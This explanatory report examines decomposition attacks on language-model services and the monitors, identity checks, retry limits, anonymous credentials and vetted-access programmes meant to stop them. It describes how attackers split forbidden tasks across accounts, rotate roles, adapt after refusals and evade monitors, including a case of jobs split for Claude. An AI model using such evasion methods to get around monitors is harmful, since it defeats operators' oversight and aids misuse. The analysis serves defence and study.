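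When the same policy kept a separate log for each recognisable group of requests, it refused no matched benign requests but stopped no attacks. The team also calculated that a policy that knows who will combine the answers would stop every attack and refuse no benign requests. Knowing who combines the answers would therefore reduce the share of these benign requests refused from a fifth to zero.

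The ordinary monitors couldn't distinguish the attacker from other people who wanted the same piece of a forbidden task. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, they typically refused attack requests only about 3% more often than matched benign ones. Failure to recognize requests for such a piece was not the main problem, since five of the eight scoring methods distinguished them from unrelated messages with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99.

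### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of missing linkage than about particular monitors. Four of the policies used the same small judge, a language model with 2 billion parameters that read at most 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched benign requests opened with more than 400 characters of background text, so the judge didn't reach the actual question in them. The team had planned to test a larger judge but dropped it because of the cost. A better implementation might well improve on the results in the table, but better comprehension can't give a monitor more than the policy with perfect knowledge already had.

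Sun and colleagues caution that the tasks were synthetic and came from one field, and that they constructed the traffic themselves. They know of no public data that reliably show which accounts belong together or who shares answers. An operator therefore can't use the results to estimate how often such attacks happen or to judge whether its own users resemble the favourable case. Many of the similar tasks also came from the same broad groups as the training tasks, and there were only 11 families of new tasks.

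Rotating the attacker's role also makes the attacker's requests indistinguishable from ordinary ones by design, which is the assumption behind the one-attempt limit. The experiment therefore measures what happens when that assumption holds, but it can't show how often real attackers satisfy it.

An operator could also object that the refusal rates look high only because they exclude most of the traffic. If requests for the protected pieces make up 0.061% of harmless traffic, as in one of the team's tests, refusing 25.49% of them affects only about one harmless request in 6,400. Some operators might accept that to prevent a serious harm. But the refusals would fall on the same small group of people, who might need this help for their work. The share of harmless requests refused would also grow with the number of forbidden tasks, and a real service has to guard against far more than 91. The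 policy with perfect knowledge needs a complete list of those tasks and their pieces, which no operator has.

### Refusals by databases and by monitors

Refusals can leak information in databases too. In Shmatikov's example of three values that add up to 15, the auditor's refusal reveals the secret itself. Someone who can't get an answer about motors from a language model learns something about the monitor from the refusal, but nothing about motors.

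In a database, a simulatable auditor makes refusals harmless by making them predictable from what the asker already knows. This remedy doesn't carry over to a monitor, because predictable refusals would weaken it by letting an attacker plan to avoid them.

Database operators can also plan for collusion by limiting each account's leakage. If joint leakage grows with the square root of the number of accounts, an operator confident that no more than fifty accounts collude can set each account's limit at about a seventh of the acceptable total. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* describes an audit that certifies such a limit for any group up to a stated size. According to the paper, colluders who deliberately vary their behaviour may distort the audit's estimate of how many they are.

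In a decomposition attack, the harm builds up less gradually. Two of the three answers may be worthless until the third completes the robot. Assuming that at most fifty accounts collude doesn't help, because three are enough to carry out the attack.

The two-worlds argument also applies to databases, but there a shared privacy budget protects people even if the operator doesn't know who is colluding, and askers still get useful approximate counts until the budget runs out. A language-model service has no equivalent of an approximate count, so it can only give the last asker the missing piece or withhold it.

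### What the successful monitors assume

Other studies have found that monitors can catch a large share of decomposition attacks. Their results don't contradict the limit, because in each case something connected the pieces or set them apart from ordinary traffic:

| Monitor | What connected the pieces | Harmless traffic in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation monitors | They were all in one transcript | Harmless conversations made up of several steps |
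| Clustering across accounts | Similar, mildly suspicious content | Ordinary work by coding and web agents |
| TwinGate | A common purpose that the encoder had learned to recognise | General instructions, questions and chat |
| The ten policies above | Nothing that reliably showed who combined the answers | Requests for the same pieces, plus unrelated messages |

Conversation monitors have the easiest task, because all the answers in a conversation presumably go to the same reader. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor versions on agent transcripts. Their best approach, based on the agent's actions instead of the user's messages, reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks.

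Even then, all the monitors did poorly at timing their alarms on decomposition attacks. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the forbidden goal, since an earlier alarm interrupts work that is still harmless and a later one can't prevent the damage. Reliable linkage would make detection much easier, but operators still wouldn't know exactly when to intervene.

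The clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues works across accounts, so it seems closer to the hard case, where accounts cannot be linked. It relies on subtle features that the pieces of an attack share because they serve the same goal. Brown and colleagues report that it helps when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence. The background traffic was ordinary software and web tasks, so a cluster of suspicious requests probably did come from an attacker. Many honest users who wanted the same pieces could have produced a similar cluster.

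In the TwinGate test, Sun and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the system blocked any of its pieces, whoever sent them. This measure is sensible if only attackers ask for those pieces. If honest users ask for them too, the system may block an honest user instead of an attacker, as it would in the second of the two worlds.

Real attackers don't always hide as well as the limit assumes. In a case that Brown and colleagues cite, attackers with about thirty targets around the world used a program to split their operation into small, innocent-looking jobs for Claude. Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. A monitor that looks for such evidence can catch careless attackers and those who reuse their methods, but not those whose requests look like everyone else's.

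## Verified identity and restricted access

A service can't tell from requests alone who will combine the answers, so it needs other evidence or has to limit what each person can obtain. Sun and colleagues suggest several measures, including reliable linkage, payment, rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials. They caution that these measures make access harder for honest users and that attackers may get around them.

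### Identity checks and payment

Most accounts start with weak evidence of identity. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, a new Claude user enters a phone number from a supported location and then a six-digit code. This shows that the user controls the number, but one person can have several numbers, and people without a supported number can't join.

A government document is stronger evidence of identity. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes for a live selfie. If two accounts present the same document, a service can treat their requests as one history, which would reveal someone who asks about batteries from one account and motors from another.

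This works only if the service compares identity documents across accounts and requires them from everyone who could supply a piece of an attack. Anthropic requests them only in certain cases. It says it uses the data solely to confirm people's identities and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and it doesn't mention matching accounts.

Even universal identity checks would miss three friends who each show a genuine passport and share their answers. They would also miss someone who gets one of the answers from another company, or from a model downloaded to their own computer. Some attackers also specialise in false identities. Brown and colleagues cite a group that used language models to apply for remote jobs under fake names.

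Verifying a person's name also reveals little about their purpose. Brown and colleagues describe the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other things, he asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question many people ask for ordinary reasons.

Identity checks exclude people without an accepted ID. Anthropic rejects digital IDs, temporary paper IDs and student cards. OpenAI also sometimes asks for a government ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions.

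Payment records can also help a service link accounts, because two accounts that use the same card may belong to the same person. But a company card can cover many employees, and one person can have several cards. Fees also make it more expensive to use many accounts. At $20 a month each, the three accounts in the robot example would cost $60 a month, which would discourage some students but hardly a determined attacker. A fee might have hampered the Iranian operator, whose accounts were free.

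### Limits on repeated attempts

New accounts also give an attacker more chances to repeat a blocked request. Sun and colleagues calculated how this affects protection when the service can't distinguish the attacker's requests from ordinary ones, and ordinary users also try again after a refusal. The chance of stopping an attack is at most

β / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)β)),

where β is the share of ordinary requests that the service is willing to refuse, *d* is the share of ordinary users who want the task's least popular piece, and *R* is the number of attempts each person can make. If β is 1% and *d* is 2%, the limits are:

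| Attempts per person | Best possible chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5% |

To stop an attacker who can try five times, the monitor must refuse all five attempts. Each ordinary user who wants the same piece is then also refused five times instead of once. If the service counts only the ordinary users who never get an answer, the number of attempts does not affect the limit.

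Attackers can also learn from refusals. In one of the team's tests, an attacker who adapted to refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach. A service that caps new accounts therefore also needs to cap retries within each account, but then someone whose harmless question it blocks by mistake may not be able to rephrase it.

### Credentials that hide the name

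Cryptography allows a person to prove that they hold only one account without telling the service who they are. One way to do this works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It then signs a secret number on the applicant's device without seeing the number.
2. When the person opens an account, the device combines the secret number with the service's name to produce a tag. Nobody can work backwards from the tag to the secret.
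3. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the tag comes from a signed secret without revealing which one.

A person always gets the same tag at a given service, so they can't pose as two customers there. The tag is different at each service, so companies can't use it to track people across services.

This protection against tracking also prevents companies from noticing that the same person asked one of them about batteries and another about motors. Friends with their own credentials can still pool their answers, and someone could lend or sell the use of their credential. Anyone who can't satisfy the issuer loses access to every service that requires a credential.

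Honest users would also lose some privacy, because someone who asks about their health from a separate account could no longer keep that account separate from their main one. The service could let tags change every month, but then it couldn't link an attacker's requests from one month to the next.

### Sharing reports between companies

Companies could detect more misuse by telling one another about it. Describing a method helps others recognise attackers who reuse it, and identifying an account holder could stop a banned person from moving to a competitor.

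Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reports that OpenAI already works with other laboratories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to develop common standards for threat models and safeguards. A company can't learn from such standards which of its users another company has banned.

A company can report only what it notices, and it may notice nothing if it supplied just one piece of the answer. The developer of a downloadable model doesn't receive the requests that people make on their own computers.

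Sharing flags between companies would also spread mistakes, since most of the people a monitor flags may be innocent. If companies shared flags automatically, a nurse wrongly flagged by one could lose access to all of them. Sharing only confirmed cases, with a right of appeal, would reduce that risk but take longer.

### Models for approved users

Leading laboratories now reserve some abilities for users they have vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only through verification programmes.

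Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. OpenAI has two under the name Daybreak. Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced in September. NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that it has more than 650 partners. In late 2026 the programmes compare as follows:

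| Programme or tier | Who can join | Main purpose | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking for flaws | An individual's access covers only that person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
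| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive security work | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorised tests and research on vulnerabilities | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and core technology platforms | Finding and fixing flaws | Internal security teams only |

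Applicants to Anthropic's programme must verify their identity or business. A company's own red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, must also provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk.

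OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from reselling access or passing on other people's requests. Anthropic requires approved firms to get separate permission before serving customers. These rules matter for linkage because a reseller could hide hundreds of strangers behind one approved account.

Biology has separate programmes. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, which left most biologists with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic had developed a Mythos programme for the life sciences with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply.

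OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to prove their identity and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must also have controls against misuse by their own staff and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Access to GPT-Rosalind, which is for frontier life-science research, requires a separate application.

Blocking a whole field, such as biology, for everyone except approved users can stop a decomposition attack that needs a piece from that field, but it also shuts out biologists who haven't been approved. This resembles Sun and colleagues' favourable case, in which the service recognises many of the honest users and refuses the rest. The block doesn't help if all the pieces are ordinary programming questions that the public model answers.

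Approving an organisation also lets the service judge requests from its accounts together. But a dishonest employee of an approved organisation may not need to split a request, since the service refuses fewer of their requests. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce this risk. Anthropic normally requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, but it exempts some organisations, which makes their requests harder to compare later.

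There is little public evidence that these programmes reduce misuse. In its Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says it doesn't expect the extra checks to prevent all misuse, but says they greatly reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. The number of approved partners measures defenders' access and can't be used to tell how many attackers the checks kept out.

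### Secure facilities for official statistics

Statistical offices have long used a similar arrangement for records too sensitive to publish. To work with the US Census Bureau's confidential files, for example, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. The researcher proposes a project, and the Bureau decides whether to approve it.
2. The researcher passes a background check and swears a lifelong oath of secrecy. Breaking it can mean up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.
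3. The researcher analyses the records in a secure facility or over an approved connection, and can't take copies away.
4. Staff check the results before the researcher may remove or publish them.

The last step is a form of inference control. A checker may reject a table that would expose someone, either alone or combined with an earlier one. If the office keeps one record of everything it has released, researchers can't avoid the check by submitting their tables separately. But the checkers then have the same task as a query auditor, and they can't check every combination of tables by hand.

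The case for these facilities rests mainly on experience. Many approved researchers have used confidential records over several decades, and few disclosures by them are publicly known. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because it may go unnoticed when a researcher remembers a neighbour's record or someone combines two published tables. The Bureau also considered its 2010 census tables safe until its own staff reconstructed the underlying records.

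Approved users of a language model usually get its answers immediately and can take them anywhere. Some arrangements are closer to a secure facility. When a security firm uses Claude on a customer's behalf under Anthropic's programme, the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Google kept an earlier security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, inside CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026), this let Google enable defensive functions and disable other cyber activity.

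Limits on what leaves the system protect against decomposition better than an identity check does, because they still apply when several users cooperate. They work better for tasks with a definite product, such as a repaired program, than for open-ended questions.

### Privacy, anonymity and fair access

Identity checks attach a name to chat histories that are already sensitive. Anthropic responds that its contractor, Persona, holds the ID images, that neither company may use them for marketing, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. Botcrawl's *Claude Now Requires ID Verification Through Persona* objects that this only moves the sensitive data to another company. The objection is fair, though a credential that hides the user's name would address much of it.

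Security researchers also lose the option of working anonymously. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme, which requires a verified identity for offensive research, to the rules that make banks verify their customers. Anthropic replies that everyday work, such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws, needs no approval. That doesn't help a researcher who needs to test an exploit and has good reason to hide their name.

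Critics also complain that private companies choose who gets the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry. OpenAI says it uses objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI also backs a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

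Anthropic accepts small testing firms if they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. But independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, however skilled they are.

In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said it also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. DIGIT reports that US export controls also restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the government lifted them.

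Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* suggests that identity checks could drive some honest users to other services. Attackers can leave too, and if they move to a service with weaker checks, the first company's figures improve without any reduction in harm.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Google responds to this kind of objection by saying that restricted access gives defenders a head start in fixing flaws. That argument holds only while the restricted models can do things that downloadable ones can't; after that, the restriction mainly burdens people who obey it.
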